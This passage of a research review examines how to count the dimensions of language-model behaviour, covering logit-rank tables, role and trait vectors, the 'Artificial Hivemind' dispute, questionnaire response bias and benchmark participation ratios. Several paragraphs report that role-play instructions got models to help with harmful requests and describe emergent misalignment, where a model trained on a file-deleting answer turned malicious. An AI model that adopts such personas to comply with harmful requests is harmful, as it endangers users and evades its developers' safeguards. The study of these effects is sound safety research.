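The output-layer limit applies only to the next token. The larger table that Golowich and colleagues studied covers tokens further ahead. Each row is a preceding text, and each column combines a continuation with one token that could follow it. The entry is that token's log-probability, given the preceding text and the continuation, minus the average log-probability over the whole vocabulary. If the columns included every continuation up to a certain length, a single row would contain everything needed to generate text of that length.

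If this table had rank exactly d, then d numbers would be enough to summarize any preceding text for predicting what follows. The researchers prove that such a model is equivalent to a system that stores d numbers and updates them with a linear rule after each token.

A narrow output layer doesn't guarantee a low rank in the larger table. Suppose a model has a width of one. The next-token scores after any text are then a multiple of one fixed pattern, but the multiple can differ freely from text to text. For three preceding texts and three continuations, the multiples could be:

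| | Continuation 1 | Continuation 2 | Continuation 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Text 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Text 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

This table has a rank of three, but a similar one with 1,000 texts and 1,000 continuations could have a rank as high as 1,000. A low rank in the larger table is therefore a finding about the model.

For their main results, Golowich and colleagues used short fragments of Wikipedia articles, with 50 to 200 characters in each preceding text. They kept the 50 most likely tokens for each continuation, and the largest table had about 10,000 rows and 500,000 columns. Tables with 200 tokens per continuation, or with 50 random ones, gave similar results. The continuations came from different articles than the preceding texts, so most cells pair the start of one passage with the end of another. The results therefore cover short, often incoherent text rather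 than long conversations.

### How fast the directions shrink

A table's singular values measure the size of its directions, and their squares play the same role as eigenvalues. For OLMo-7b, an open model with 7 billion parameters, the ith singular value was roughly proportional to 1/i^0.536. The squares therefore fall as about 1/i^1.07, only slightly faster than the 1/n pattern that Stringer and colleagues reported for mouse visual cortex. Golowich and colleagues also tested four trained models with 1 to 1.4 billion parameters, including one with a different architecture. They tested one of the four on scientific papers, code, mathematics and web pages. Most of the singular value exponents were slightly above 0.5.

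An exponent of 0.5 is a threshold because the squares then fall as 1/i, and the sum of 1/i grows without limit. Above 0.5, the sum of the squares is finite, so a fixed number of directions can capture 90% of the squared magnitude, or any other share below 100%, however large the table becomes. Below 0.5, the number needed for a high share grows in proportion to the table. An untrained version of OLMo-1b had an exponent of 0.374, so training seems to move models across the threshold.

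The researchers also checked whether the pattern changed with the size of the table. The exponent was almost the same in tables with 2 to 16 times fewer entries, so they expect the pattern to continue in larger ones. However, they also report that the exponent tended to fall slightly as tables grew, and at 0.536 it is already close to the threshold.

The researchers built the table at successive stages of OLMo-1b's training, using the same set of about 4,000 preceding texts and 4,000 continuations each time. At each stage, they measured how well a low-rank version of the table reproduced the model's next-token probabilities. The error fell sharply early on, then rose slowly toward its final value. The researchers leave the cause open, but perhaps the model first learned broad patterns, such as which words are common, and added finer distinctions later.

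The leading directions seem to reflect the content of the texts. For example, the row for a passage about an airstrip in Nigeria was most similar to the row for a passage about a Canadian air base. When the researchers shuffled the tokens of the continuations into nonsense, the leading directions among the preceding texts still overlapped with the original ones far more than random directions would. The leading directions also overlapped between every pair of trained models.

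### How low is "low rank"?

Golowich and colleagues describe the table as approximately low-rank. To see what this means in practice, we can assume that the exponent of 0.536 holds exactly, from the first direction to the last, and calculate the estimators from earlier sections:

| Directions in the table | Participation ratio | Effective rank | Directions for 90% of the squared magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|
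| 10,000 | 35 | 410 | 2,600 |
| 1 billion | 84 | 34,000 | 14 million |
| Unlimited | 137 | 23 million | 44 trillion |

The first row describes a table of the size the researchers built, and the other two are extrapolations far beyond any data. All three estimators eventually level off because the exponent is above 0.5, but only the participation ratio levels off at a low number. 137 directions would capture only about a third of the squared magnitude, so a reader told that the model's behavior has "137 dimensions" could wrongly expect that many directions to reproduce it.

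The limits are also very sensitive to the exponent. If it were 0.52 instead of 0.536, the participation ratio for 10,000 directions would rise only from 35 to 44, but its limit would triple to about 415, and at 0.5 there would be no limit. The slight downward drift the researchers observed is therefore enough to make the last row of the table unreliable.

The fitted exponent also leaves out the largest singular value. The researchers did not subtract each column's average, so this value probably reflects scores that all the preceding texts share. Leaving it out is reasonable if the aim is to measure how behavior varies from text to text. If it were included and held half of the measured table's squared magnitude, the participation ratio would be about 4 instead of 35.

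The table is still far from random. Independent random numbers in a table with 10,000 rows and 500,000 columns would give a participation ratio of about 9,800. The untrained model's exponent of 0.374 would give about 525, which is the better baseline because even an untrained network tends to treat similar texts similarly. Relative to that baseline, training concentrates the variation about fifteenfold, although the comparison is between an untrained 1-billion-parameter model and a trained 7-billion-parameter model.

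In a follow-up study, *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank*, Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025) had OLMo2-1b generate 4,000 preceding texts and 4,000 continuations of up to 20 tokens each. They approximated the table with between 5 and 500 directions and calculated the average error per entry. The error fell roughly as the number of directions to the power −0.1, and it hardly changed when they used half or a quarter of the entries. At that rate, going from 5 directions to 500 removes only 37% of the error, and halving the error takes about 1,000 times as many directions.

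The same paper proves that an algorithm could efficiently learn a copy of any model whose table is close enough to low-rank, using the model's scores on chosen texts. The researchers acknowledge that the proof requires the error to fall much faster than it does in OLMo2-1b, so the theorem doesn't establish that real models are simple enough to copy this way.

Judging the approximation by errors in the table's entries may be too strict, since a large error in the score of a very unlikely token barely affects what the model writes. In their first study, Golowich and colleagues also compared the next-token probabilities implied by the real and approximate tables. The gap shrank as a power of the number of directions, including in larger tables. A low-rank table could therefore predict a model's typical next words fairly well while missing much of the detail in its scores.

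A model's behavior could be complex even if its rank were exactly low. The researchers show that a rank-two model can produce "noisy parity", in which one token usually records whether the number of 1s in certain earlier positions is odd or even. Computer scientists widely believe that no efficient algorithm can learn this pattern from examples alone.

### Dimensions of role-play

The role averages that Lu and colleagues collected, called role vectors, help show how much a model can change its character, which lists of text fragments don't reveal. Their judge model separated responses that fully took on the role from those in which the model still identified itself as an AI. A role could therefore provide two vectors, such as "fully robot" and "somewhat robot", which is why all three models have more vectors than the 275 roles.

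The researchers repeated the analysis with 240 character traits, such as calmness or sarcasm. For each trait, they took the model's average activations when it expressed the trait and subtracted the average when it suppressed the trait.

| Model | Role vectors | Components for 70% of the variance between roles | Components for 70% of the variance between traits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | 448 | 4 | 4 |
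| Qwen 3 32B | 463 | 8 | 4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 377 | 19 | 7 |

Very different spectra can reach the 70% threshold with the same number of components. Llama's 19 components are compatible with a participation ratio from about 2 to 38, depending on how evenly the variance is spread. The difference between Gemma and Llama may also be partly noise, since some role vectors could average as few as ten responses, and noisier averages take more components to explain.

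The first component separates fantastical characters from assistant-like roles, and it ordered the roles in nearly the same way in all three models (correlations above 0.92). Later components were less similar across models, and Gemma's third component was almost unrelated to those of the other two. The researchers included both "fully" and "somewhat" versions of a role in the table, which probably strengthens the first component. Having both versions adds variation between speaking as a character and speaking as an AI, which is close to what this component measures.

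Lu and colleagues also found nearly the same components in the base version of Gemma, before its training as an assistant, and suggest that models acquire these components from their original training text. However, the base model processed responses that the assistant version had written, so the similarity may partly reflect the text that both versions received.

In *Where is the Mind?*, a philosophical paper about which parts of a language model might count as a mind, Beckmann and Butlin (2026) describe this space of characters as "remarkably low-dimensional". They contrast Gemma's four components with the thousands of numbers in its activations. But a table of 448 averages can have at most 447 dimensions, and the four components leave out 30% of the variance between roles.

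Role components also explain only a small part of the variation in a model's activations during normal use. Across 18,777 ordinary assistant responses, Lu and colleagues found that the components explained between 19.4% and 33.6% of the variance, depending on the model. They think the rest probably reflects the content and grammar of the responses. A model's behavior changes a great deal when it writes about tax law instead of gardening, even if its character stays the same.

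### Dimensions of trait words

*Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs* (Geng, Abend and colleagues, 2026) found even fewer dominant directions using a longer list of traits. The study used Qwen 2.5-7B-Instruct and 385 scales, each with two opposite ends, such as joyful and miserable. For each end, the model played five fictional characters known for that trait in ten everyday situations, with three responses to each. A judge model discarded responses that didn't express the trait strongly. For each scale, the researchers subtracted the average activations for one end from the average for the other, which gave a vector of 3,584 numbers.

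The first component, which contrasts traits such as knowledgeable and ignorant, explained 37% of the variance. The second, which contrasts traits such as warm and cold, explained 22%, and the third explained less than 10%. Two dimensions therefore describe the largest patterns reasonably well, but they greatly underestimate how many exist, since the participation ratio was 5.16 and it took 21 components to reach 90% of the variance.

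These patterns are unlikely to be accidental. Independent random numbers in a table of this shape would give a participation ratio of about 350. The researchers also compared the model with 77 million volunteer ratings of fictional characters. For every pair of scales, they calculated how closely the two vectors matched in the model and how closely the volunteers' two sets of ratings matched. Across all pairs, these two measures correlated at 0.77.

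Using fictional characters could have inflated that agreement and lowered the number of dimensions. The researchers chose the characters from the same human ratings, and only 877 characters filled the 3,850 places in the experiment. Two scales that used the same characters would tend to have similar vectors, even if the model treated the traits as unrelated. Geng and colleagues checked this on 220 scales by naming only the trait in the instructions. The agreement with people fell from 0.78 to 0.64, so most of it didn't depend on the characters. They don't report how the number of components changed.

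The result also depends on the list of scales. Joyful–miserable, sunny–gloomy and grumpy–cheery all measure something close to cheerfulness, so including all three strengthens a single component.

### What averaging removes

Both studies average many responses into one vector, which lowers the dimension they find. Suppose a model's responses vary along 155 directions. Five come from differences between roles, and each has a variance of 10. The other 150 come from the question, the wording and chance, and each has a variance of 1. Roles then account for 25% of the variance, within the range Lu and colleagues found for their role components in ordinary chats.

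Averaging 1,200 independent responses for each role divides the variance along the other 150 directions by 1,200 but preserves the differences between roles.

| Rows of the table | Participation ratio | Components for 70% of the variance |
|---|---|---|
| Single responses | 62 | 95 |
| Averages of 1,200 responses | 5 | 4 |

The model's behavior is identical in both rows. Averaging removes random variation in the responses, so it is the right choice for comparing roles, but not for measuring everything the model does.

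Averaging removes some systematic variation. A model playing a ghost might answer questions about death at length and questions about office work in a few words, while a model playing a consultant does the opposite. If the two roles had the same average vector, the table would show no difference between them. Lu and colleagues asked the same 240 questions in every role, so a table with a row for each combination of role and question could reveal these patterns. It would still miss changes within a response, because the researchers also averaged over each response's tokens. It would show little about how much repeated answers to a single prompt differ, which must be measured separately.

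### From internal states to behavior

The best evidence that these directions affect what a model writes comes from the direction associated with the assistant role. Lu and colleagues instructed models to play characters that would help with harmful requests, and these instructions worked 65% to 89% of the time. Pushing the activations toward the assistant end greatly reduced harmful responses. In two of the models, intervening only when the activations moved too far from that end cut harmful responses by nearly 60% without lowering scores on four tests of ability.

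The same direction also helps predict behavior without any intervention. The researchers had models play a role in one exchange and then asked them a harmful question. The further the first response was from the assistant end, the more often the model answered the question harmfully. The correlations were 0.39 to 0.52, so position along this direction accounts for about 15% to 27% of the variation in harmful responses. Models playing an angel and models playing a demon were at a similar distance from the assistant, but those playing a demon gave harmful answers more often.

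Beckmann and Butlin argue that a few directions of this kind act as gateways that affect behavior in almost every context. They point to emergent misalignment. In one example, researchers trained a model to answer a coding question with a command that deletes files, and the model then gave a malicious answer about dinner guests. Other researchers have produced and suppressed similar behavior by pushing activations along a single direction. This works in a model's middle layers but has almost no effect in the late ones, which suggests the direction influences the choice of response rather than merely reflecting it.

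Experiments like these show that particular directions matter, but not how many there are. Other researchers have identified seven such directions in two small models, including ones for flattery, humor and apathy. Beckmann and Butlin point out that directions found one trait at a time are not fully independent, and that training can shift several of them together. The seven traits could therefore span fewer than seven dimensions.

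Most of the components in the role and trait studies have no causal evidence behind them. Lu and colleagues interpreted their later components by looking at which roles scored high and low, and they say that understanding them properly would require steering experiments. Geng and colleagues didn't test whether their directions affect what the model writes, but they did show that the directions carry information about text the model hadn't written. When the model processed quotations from 256 characters it had not played in the experiment, its activations gave personality profiles that typically correlated at 0.33 with human ratings.

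To count behavioral dimensions, researchers would have to push the activations along each component in turn and measure how the responses change. Two components that changed the responses in the same way would count as one dimension, and a component that changed nothing would not count.

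## Does the estimate survive rewording the prompts?

Rewording a prompt can more than triple the estimated dimension of models' answers, although most rewordings researchers have tested also changed the request itself. On questionnaires, models' answers also depend heavily on whether a statement describes a trait or its opposite, so an apparent personality trait may only be a habit of agreeing or disagreeing.

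### The "Artificial Hivemind" dispute

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) argued that language models give very similar answers to open-ended requests. They gave 25 models 100 such requests and collected 50 responses to each request from every model. They embedded the responses and measured how similar pairs were, on a scale where 1 means two embeddings point in the same direction. In 79% of cases, one model's responses to a request had an average similarity above 0.8. For pairs of different models, the averages ranged from 0.71 to 0.82.

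Their main example was a request for a metaphor about time. When they plotted the 1,250 responses along the first two principal components, they saw two clusters, a large one based on "time is a river" and a smaller one based on "time is a weaver".

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues repeated the exercise in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) with 15 mostly newer models and 12 topics, collecting 50 responses per model and topic. The first two components explained only 25–41% of the variance, and reaching 90% took 60 to 110 components. If the responses had formed two tight clusters, one component would have explained most of the variance, because the clusters would differ mainly along a single direction. Three clustering methods found 4 to 52 groups per topic.

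Those counts reflect differences in phrasing as well as in ideas, so the researchers had another model, Claude Fable 5, label what each response compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5% of the 750 responses, a sculptor in 18.4% and a weaver in 13.6%. Among the 617 responses that offered only one metaphor, 85.1% used a river. In responses that Jiang and colleagues shared from 43 of their own models, 90.2% used a river and only 3.3% used weaving. The description of two clusters was therefore wrong, but answers to this request are very concentrated.

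In a revised version of their paper, Jiang and colleagues describe "two visually prominent regions in the 2D projection". They also say that the responses to unrelated requests they used for comparison, which had similarities of only 0.1 to 0.2, are not a matched baseline.

For a better baseline, Schaeffer and colleagues compared responses that answered the same request with different ideas. Their typical similarity was 0.70 to 0.72, and between 20% and 32% of pairs exceeded 0.8, depending on how the researchers identified ideas. Jiang and colleagues had reported that 61% of all pairs answering the same request exceeded 0.8, even with a sampling method meant to increase variety. The convergence is real but smaller than the original comparison suggested. Nobody knows whether people's answers would vary more. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers but suspected that language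 models had written most of them.

The models are also not interchangeable. Schaeffer and colleagues' averages over the 12 topics imply that 56% of the variance lay within models and 44% between the models' average responses. Some of the 44% may come from differences in style, since only five of the 15 models answered the time request with lists of metaphors. The original study also suggests that the models differ. Jiang and colleagues found that the 50 most similar responses to a request came from about eight different models on average, whereas fully interchangeable models would give about 22 and completely distinct ones would give one.

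### Less variety, more dimensions

Schaeffer and colleagues measured spread as the average dissimilarity between pairs of responses, which for these embeddings equals the total variance. Within a single model, "time" had the smallest spread of the 12 topics but the highest participation ratio and the second-highest effective rank.

Both results can be true because spread is the sum of the eigenvalues, while the participation ratio and effective rank depend only on each eigenvalue's share of that sum. Suppose a model always compares time to a river, and its phrasing varies slightly in 14 directions, each with a variance of 0.01. Using a second metaphor half the time might add one direction with a variance of 0.08.

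| Metaphors used | Total variance | Participation ratio | Effective rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 0.14 | 14 | 14 |
| Two | 0.22 | 6.2 | 10.3 |

The second metaphor makes the responses more varied, but both dimension counts fall because one direction now accounts for 36% of the variance. The example's total variances are realistic, since Schaeffer and colleagues measured 0.144 for time and 0.224 for travel. A researcher who reported only the participation ratio could mistake the more repetitive model for the more varied one, so it is important to report the total variance too.

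### Five new wordings

Schaeffer and colleagues then tried five other wordings of the request on all 12 topics and 15 models. One asked for a "creative" metaphor, one for an original metaphor without clichés, and one for a metaphor inspired by an unexpected domain. Another told the model it was a poet known for startling imagery. The last asked it to consider what most language models would write and then do something different.

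All five raised the effective rank, on average over the topics. The poet wording had the largest effect:

| Measure | Original wording | Poet wording |
|---|---|---|
| Effective rank within one model | 17.4 | 28.9 |
| Effective rank of all responses pooled | 43.7 | 120.2 |
| Participation ratio within one model | 9.3 | 19.2 |
| Participation ratio of all responses pooled | 13.8 | 44.8 |
| Effective rank of the 15 models' average responses | 6.5 | 8.1 |
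| Effective number of ideas | 3.3 | 4.0 |

The increase within models is probably underestimated because there are few responses per model. Chun and colleagues' correction for a sample of 50 would raise the within-model participation ratios from 9.3 to roughly 11 and from 19.2 to roughly 31. The dimensionality of the models' average responses changed less, but it had less room to increase because 15 averages can vary along at most 14 directions.

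The last row applies the effective-rank formula to the share of responses that express each idea. The researchers calculated this value for only two of the new wordings. It rose from 3.34 to 3.99 for the poet wording and to 3.97 for the wording that asked models to avoid the usual answer, but neither change was statistically significant. Much of the rise in effective rank could therefore reflect more varied vocabulary and sentence structure.

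However, the method could easily have missed new ideas. The labeler read 100 responses for each topic and wording, and the researchers counted an idea only if at least ten responses shared it. The proportion of responses that fitted no such idea rose from 20% to between 39% and 45%. Those responses could contain rare new ideas or be hard to classify. Among the responses that did fit, the most common idea's share fell from 48% to about 35%, so the models did rely less on their most common answer.

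Differences in response length can't explain the general pattern of gains in spread. Longer texts have more room to vary, and the median length under the new wordings ranged from 0.74 to 3.01 times the original. But across all wordings and topics, longer responses went with smaller gains (a correlation of −0.43 within models), and the poet wording produced both the shortest responses and the largest gains. Length may still have contributed to the result for the unexpected-domain wording, which tripled response length.

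Each of the five new wordings asks for originality in some way, so none is a neutral paraphrase. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a better test of wording alone on the time topic, where they replaced "about" with "involving". For the 13 models still available, the effective rank of the pooled responses rose by 3.4 to 4.6, depending on the embedding model, and the participation ratio rose by about 1. By comparison, the poet wording raised the pooled effective rank by about 76 on average. This suggests the estimates are fairly stable when the meaning stays the same, but the check covers only one topic and one changed word.

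### Response bias in questionnaires

In *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026) gave 56 models 29 scales and tasks designed for people, five for the main personality traits and 24 for attitudes to risk. They wanted to separate a model's traits from its response bias, the tendency to choose one end of a scale regardless of the statement's content.

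They did this by comparing ordinary statements with reversed ones. "I worry about things" is an ordinary statement about neuroticism, and "I keep my cool" is a reversed one. On a scale from 1 to 5, with 3 as the midpoint, the two quantities are:

- trait = 3 + (average ordinary answer − average reversed answer) ÷ 2
- bias = (average ordinary answer + average reversed answer) ÷ 2 − 3

| Respondent | "I worry about things" | "I keep my cool" | Trait | Bias |
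|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anxious person | 5 | 1 | 5 | 0 |
| Model that tends to agree | 4 | 4 | 3 | +1 |
| Model that tends to disagree | 2 | 2 | 3 | −1 |

If respondents differ mainly in the trait, those who agree more with ordinary statements will agree less with reversed ones, so the two averages will be negatively correlated. The correlation will be positive if they differ mainly in bias. For the five personality traits, the correlations ranged from −0.69 to −0.82 among 20,993 people and from 0.61 to 0.81 among the models.

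The researchers calculate the share of variance between respondents due to bias as (1 + correlation) ÷ 2, which gives 81–90% for models and 9–16% for people. The bias was weaker in the ten proprietary models than in the 46 open-weight ones, but still present.

Response bias can also make a scale look reliable. The models' answers to different items had an average correlation of 0.61 on scales with few or no reversed items, but near zero on balanced scales after Meyer and colleagues rescored the reversed items. Across the 29 scales and tasks, this average tended to be lower when the proportion of reversed items was higher (r = −0.95). The relationship stayed strong when they changed the order of the options, showed models the earlier questions, or used the models' answer probabilities instead of their written answers.

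Bias of this size could make several traits look like one dimension. Suppose five traits are unrelated, and each score comes only from ordinary statements. If the same bias accounted for 85% of the variance in every score, each pair of scores would correlate at 0.85, and the participation ratio would be 1.3 instead of 5. With a bias of 12%, typical of the human sample, the ratio would be 4.7.

Using equal numbers of ordinary and reversed statements for each trait cancels the bias in the total scores, but not in a factor analysis of the individual statements. Rescoring a reversed statement changes the sign of its correlations but not the eigenvalues, so the bias will still appear as an extra factor. An analyst can recognize this factor because, before rescoring, ordinary and reversed statements load on it in the same direction. The five-factor questionnaire that Contreras wrote for language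 models would need the same check.

Meyer and colleagues conclude that the profiles are not properties of the models. This is convincing for traits such as neuroticism, but each model's bias was fairly stable within one questionnaire. The bias is a repeatable tendency in how a model answers a certain format, so it is partly a property of the model, even though it is a poor guide to how anxious or risk-seeking the model's behavior is. The sample also includes many small models, and five of the 56 gave the same answer to every personality item.

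### One questionnaire, four to seven factors

Even when the wording stays the same, the number of factors can depend on which model answers. Vogelsmeier, Oliveira and colleagues (2025), in *Delving Into the Psychology of Machines*, asked five models to simulate 1,000 students each. Every simulated student answered the same 44 statements about motivation and study habits. The questionnaire was designed to measure five factors, and most studies of human students have found four or five.

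| Model | Factors according to parallel analysis |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2 Flash | 4 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 5 |
| Mistral Large | 5 |
| GPT-4o | 6 |
| LLaMA 3.1-8B | 7 |

These are within-model estimates, because the rows of each table are students simulated by one model. An estimate can match the expected number of factors even when the factors themselves differ. Claude's answers gave the expected five, but three of the intended factors merged into one and smaller groups of statements split off. Neither the standard five-factor structure nor the four-factor alternative fitted any model's answers well.

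Some of the differences may come from how the models handled reversed statements, of which the questionnaire has only four. In the Claude and Gemini data, these mostly loaded in the opposite direction to the ordinary statements, as they should. In the other three models' data, they did not group properly with the statements they belonged with. A model that misreads reversed statements, or agrees with everything, can produce a factor unrelated to studying.

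Vogelsmeier and colleagues collected only one set of students per model, so a difference of one factor could be chance. Their results show that an estimate from one model may not apply to another. But they didn't vary the prompt, so the results don't show how much either estimate would change with a new wording.

### Crossing models with paraphrases

To separate the effects of models and wordings, researchers can give every model every paraphrase of every question. In this invented example, three models receive flattery scores under three wordings of the same request:

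| Model | Wording 1 | Wording 2 | Wording 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 64 | 60 | 56 | 60 |
| B | 56 | 40 | 24 | 40 |
| C | 60 | 50 | 40 | 50 |
| Average | 60 | 50 | 40 | 50 |

Differences between the models' averages account for about 45% of the variance in the nine scores, and differences between the wordings' averages account for another 45%. The rest is interaction, meaning that a change of wording affects some models more than others. Model B's score falls by 32 points from wording 1 to wording 3, while model A's falls by 8.

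The average effect of a wording moves all the models by the same amount, so subtracting each column's average removes it, and it can't change a between-model estimate. The interaction remains, and the variance between the three models is 11 with wording 1 alone but 171 with wording 3 alone. A study that uses only one wording can't separate this interaction from lasting differences between models. Researchers also need to repeat each prompt several times, because otherwise random variation in the answers will look like interaction.

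The same approach works for counting dimensions. For each pair of behaviors, including each behavior paired with itself, the analyst calculates the covariance across models between the first behavior under one paraphrase and the second under a different paraphrase. Effects specific to a paraphrase then average out, much as independent errors do in Chun and colleagues' method of using two complete runs. The spectrum of the resulting table describes the differences between models that persist when the wording changes.

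Interaction can raise or lower the count. In the earlier example of one ability and ten tests, the participation ratio was 3.1 because half of the variance in each test was unique to it. If that half came from the way models react to each test's wording, averaging each score over ten independent paraphrases would lower the ratio to about 1.2. Response bias lowers the count because it affects many questions in the same way, which makes separate traits look like one. Paraphrasing won't remove this bias if every version keeps the same direction and answer format, so the design should also include reversed statements and different orders of the options.

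For within-model dimensionality, sensitivity to wording is part of the model's behavior. Averaging over paraphrases of each request leaves the variation that depends on the request itself, while the variation among the paraphrases shows how much the model reacts to wording. A single count from prompts that differ in both request and wording combines the two kinds of variation.

Schaeffer and colleagues' data come close to a crossed design, since 15 models answered prompts in six wordings on 12 topics. However, they estimated the dimension separately for each wording, and their wordings were requests for different things. In *How Prompts Move Language Model Behavior*, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025) also kept the inputs and models fixed while changing the instructions, but they deliberately chose instructions that favored different judgments.

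According to Meyer and colleagues, two other teams have used designs closer to what is needed. Kriegmair and Wulff had models judge more than 100,000 words, then separated the judgments that models share from each model's directional bias and its own responses to individual words. Faulborn and colleagues studied political bias by collecting open-ended responses to many paraphrased propositions, and they included prompt sensitivity in their analysis.

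## Does the estimate hold across tasks, groups of models and scale?

The exact estimate often changes. Changing the models in a table, or how finely it records their results, can triple the estimate for a single benchmark. The ranking of benchmarks from narrow to broad is more stable.

Sha and Zhao provide the broadest evidence. They calculated participation ratios for 22 benchmarks using more than 8,400 model evaluations. Most of their tables record which models passed which tasks, and they subtracted each task's average pass rate, so these are between-model estimates. The ratios ranged from 1.2 for GAIA, a test of general-purpose agents, to 33 for one version of BigCodeBench, a set of programming tasks. The shape of the table limits some of the low ratios. The GAIA table has only three rows, one for each level of difficulty, so its ratio cannot exceed three.

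### Whole benchmarks, categories and single questions

On the Open LLM Leaderboard, the ratio is 1.7 across 4,576 models with six benchmark scores each. It rises to 4.5 with 43 subtask scores per model, but only 188 models had those scores. Because the models and the measurements both changed, this comparison can't show how much of the increase comes from finer measurement.

MMLU-Pro, a knowledge test covering 14 subjects, gives a clearer comparison. Its ratio is 1.1 when computed from the 14 subject scores and 6.8 when computed from 12,257 individual questions. Each subject score averages hundreds of questions, which removes most of the variation specific to single questions. The subject scores correlate at 0.95 on average, which implies a ratio of 14 ÷ (1 + 13 × 0.95²), or 1.1.

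Sha and Zhao nevertheless warn that coarse scores exaggerate dimension by up to five times. In their example, the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, the second component explains 26% of the variance in category scores but only 5% in individual items, possibly because a category with few items counts as much as a large one in a table of category scores but hardly at all in a table of items. Coarse scores can therefore raise or lower the estimate, depending on how the items are grouped.

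A benchmark's categories are a poor guide to its dimension. The Berkeley benchmark's 20 categories form only seven clusters, and simple function calls in Python, Java and JavaScript correlate at up to 0.84. In BigCodeBench, the ratio was about 18 for 100 tasks that all use one data-analysis library and about 19 for 100 tasks spread over seven libraries.

Sha and Zhao conclude that BigCodeBench is broad because its tasks require different kinds of logic. They found that shared libraries, difficulty and solution length explain only 10.6% of the variation in how strongly tasks correlate, and they attribute the rest to logical structure. But some of that remainder must be chance, because with 153 models, unrelated tasks would have an average absolute correlation of about 0.06, and the real tasks average only 0.13.

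How much the ratio changes depends on which test is removed. On the Open LLM Leaderboard, removing MMLU-Pro, which correlates at 0.96 with the reasoning benchmark BBH, changes the ratio by less than 0.02. Removing IFEval, which tests whether models follow precise instructions, changes it by 0.30.

### How many of BigCodeBench's dimensions recur?

The main version of BigCodeBench has a ratio of 28.9, but far fewer components pass stricter tests. When Sha and Zhao compared the table with 100 shuffled copies, only eight components exceeded the thresholds set by chance. The first was 12 times its threshold, and the eighth was only 3% above its threshold.

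Sha and Zhao also split the models into random halves 50 times and checked whether the same components appeared in both. The first component matched well (a correlation of 0.86) and the second moderately well (0.69). From the third onward, the correlations were below 0.5. They conclude that two or three dimensions are reproducible, but these correlations give strong support only for the first and weaker support for the second.

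The second component does have a plausible meaning, since it separates models that developers specialized for programming from general-purpose ones. Given one model of each kind, it would put them in the right order 94% of the time.

The split-half test may be too strict for the later components. The third, fourth, sixth and ninth explain 2.2%, 1.5%, 1.4% and 1.2% of the variance, and components of such similar size easily swap places or blend together when the sample changes. Several dimensions could recur as a group even if no single component does. Comparing the spaces spanned by the first eight components in the two halves would test this.

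### Which models are in the table

Sha and Zhao have two tables of MMLU-Pro answers with almost the same number of questions. The ratio is 6.8 for the table with 47 models and 20.8 for the one with 118. The number of models explains little of this difference, although Sha and Zhao see it as a sign that more models reveal more dimensions. Under Chun and colleagues' rule for the effect of sample size, going from 47 to 118 similar models would raise the ratio only from 6.8 to about 7.4.

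The two groups of models must therefore differ in some other way, or their developers or testers must have run the questions differently. The 118 models may be more similar in general ability, which would give smaller dimensions more weight. In SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing bugs in real software, the ratio rises from 7.9 to 30.8 when Sha and Zhao also remove differences in overall ability by subtracting each agent's average score.

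The ratio is more stable on the six-score leaderboard. It stayed between 1.49 and 2.20 in seven subgroups, including Qwen models alone and Llama models alone. BBH and MMLU-Pro correlated at 0.88 or more in all seven subgroups.

The ratio can stay stable even when the correlation between two tests changes sign. MATH (competition mathematics) and MuSR (reasoning about long stories) have a correlation of −0.64 among the 188 models with subtask scores, but about +0.5 among all 4,576 models.

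The mix of model sizes does not seem to explain most of the reversal, although Sha and Zhao largely attribute it to that. When they adjust for size, the correlation barely changes among the 188 models (−0.625) and remains positive (+0.32) among the 3,502 leaderboard models of known size. They acknowledge that selection or training style may also play a part, since the group of 188 over-represents well-known models.

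Selection alone could produce a reversal this large. If the selected models are similar in overall ability, those that do better at mathematics will tend to do worse at stories. Suppose each model's average across the two tests is calculated, and these averages spread only about 27% as widely as in the full set, while the gaps between each model's two scores vary as much as before. The correlation would then change from +0.5 to −0.64.

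The participation ratio barely reflects the change because it depends on squared correlations. For these two tests, it is 1.6 in the full set and 1.4 in the selected group. The practical difference is much larger, since a simple average of the two scores correlates at 0.87 with each test in the full set but only 0.42 in the selected group.

### Weaker and stronger models

To see whether dimension changes with capability, Sha and Zhao sorted the 4,576 leaderboard models by average score and calculated the ratio for overlapping groups of 500. The ratio was 2.65 for the weakest group, fell to 1.40 in the upper middle, and rose to 2.52 for the strongest.

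A ceiling effect could cause such a fall. As most models approach full marks on a benchmark, the variance of its scores shrinks, and the benchmarks that still separate models dominate the ratio. Sha and Zhao controlled for this by rescaling every benchmark to the same variance within each group. The downward trend became stronger, from −0.42 to −0.72 on a scale where −1 is an unbroken fall, so shrinking variance can't explain it.

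They interpret the fall as a sign that stronger models' scores are more positively correlated. A low ratio doesn't establish this, since strong negative correlations lower it just as much. Sorting models into groups by average score also tends to create negative correlations, because a model that scores higher than others in its group on one test must score lower on another to have a similar average. If every model in a group had the same average on six equally variable tests, the correlations would average −0.2. The fall could therefore reflect stronger negative correlations instead of stronger positive ones, and the correlations within each group would show which.

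The recovery among the strongest models is too large to be ordinary sampling error. When Sha and Zhao repeatedly drew 300 models from each group, the ratio averaged 2.68 at the top and 1.60 in the upper middle, with a 95% interval for the difference of 0.81 to 1.35. That interval assumes the models are independent, but many leaderboard entries are variants of one another. Sha and Zhao suggest that the ratio recovers because some top models had training focused on reasoning and others on instructions or knowledge. The recovery may not extend to today's best models, which are far ahead of the Qwen2.5-72B variants in the top group.

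On SWE-bench Verified, the ratio fell by 28% as the average agent went from solving 25% of tasks to solving 66%. The variance of a pass/fail task with pass rate *p* is *p*(1 − *p*), so it drops from 0.25 to about 0.05 when the pass rate rises from 50% to 95%. Sha and Zhao controlled for this by repeating the analysis on the 70 tasks, out of 500, whose variance had changed by less than 20%. The ratio for these tasks moved between 13.6 and 18.2 with no trend.

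This suggests that the decline came at least partly from tasks that had become too easy to separate the agents. It isn't conclusive, because the 70 tasks are unusual, with a ratio about twice that of the full benchmark. Difficulty can also change while variance stays constant, since pass rates of 30% and 70% give the same variance.

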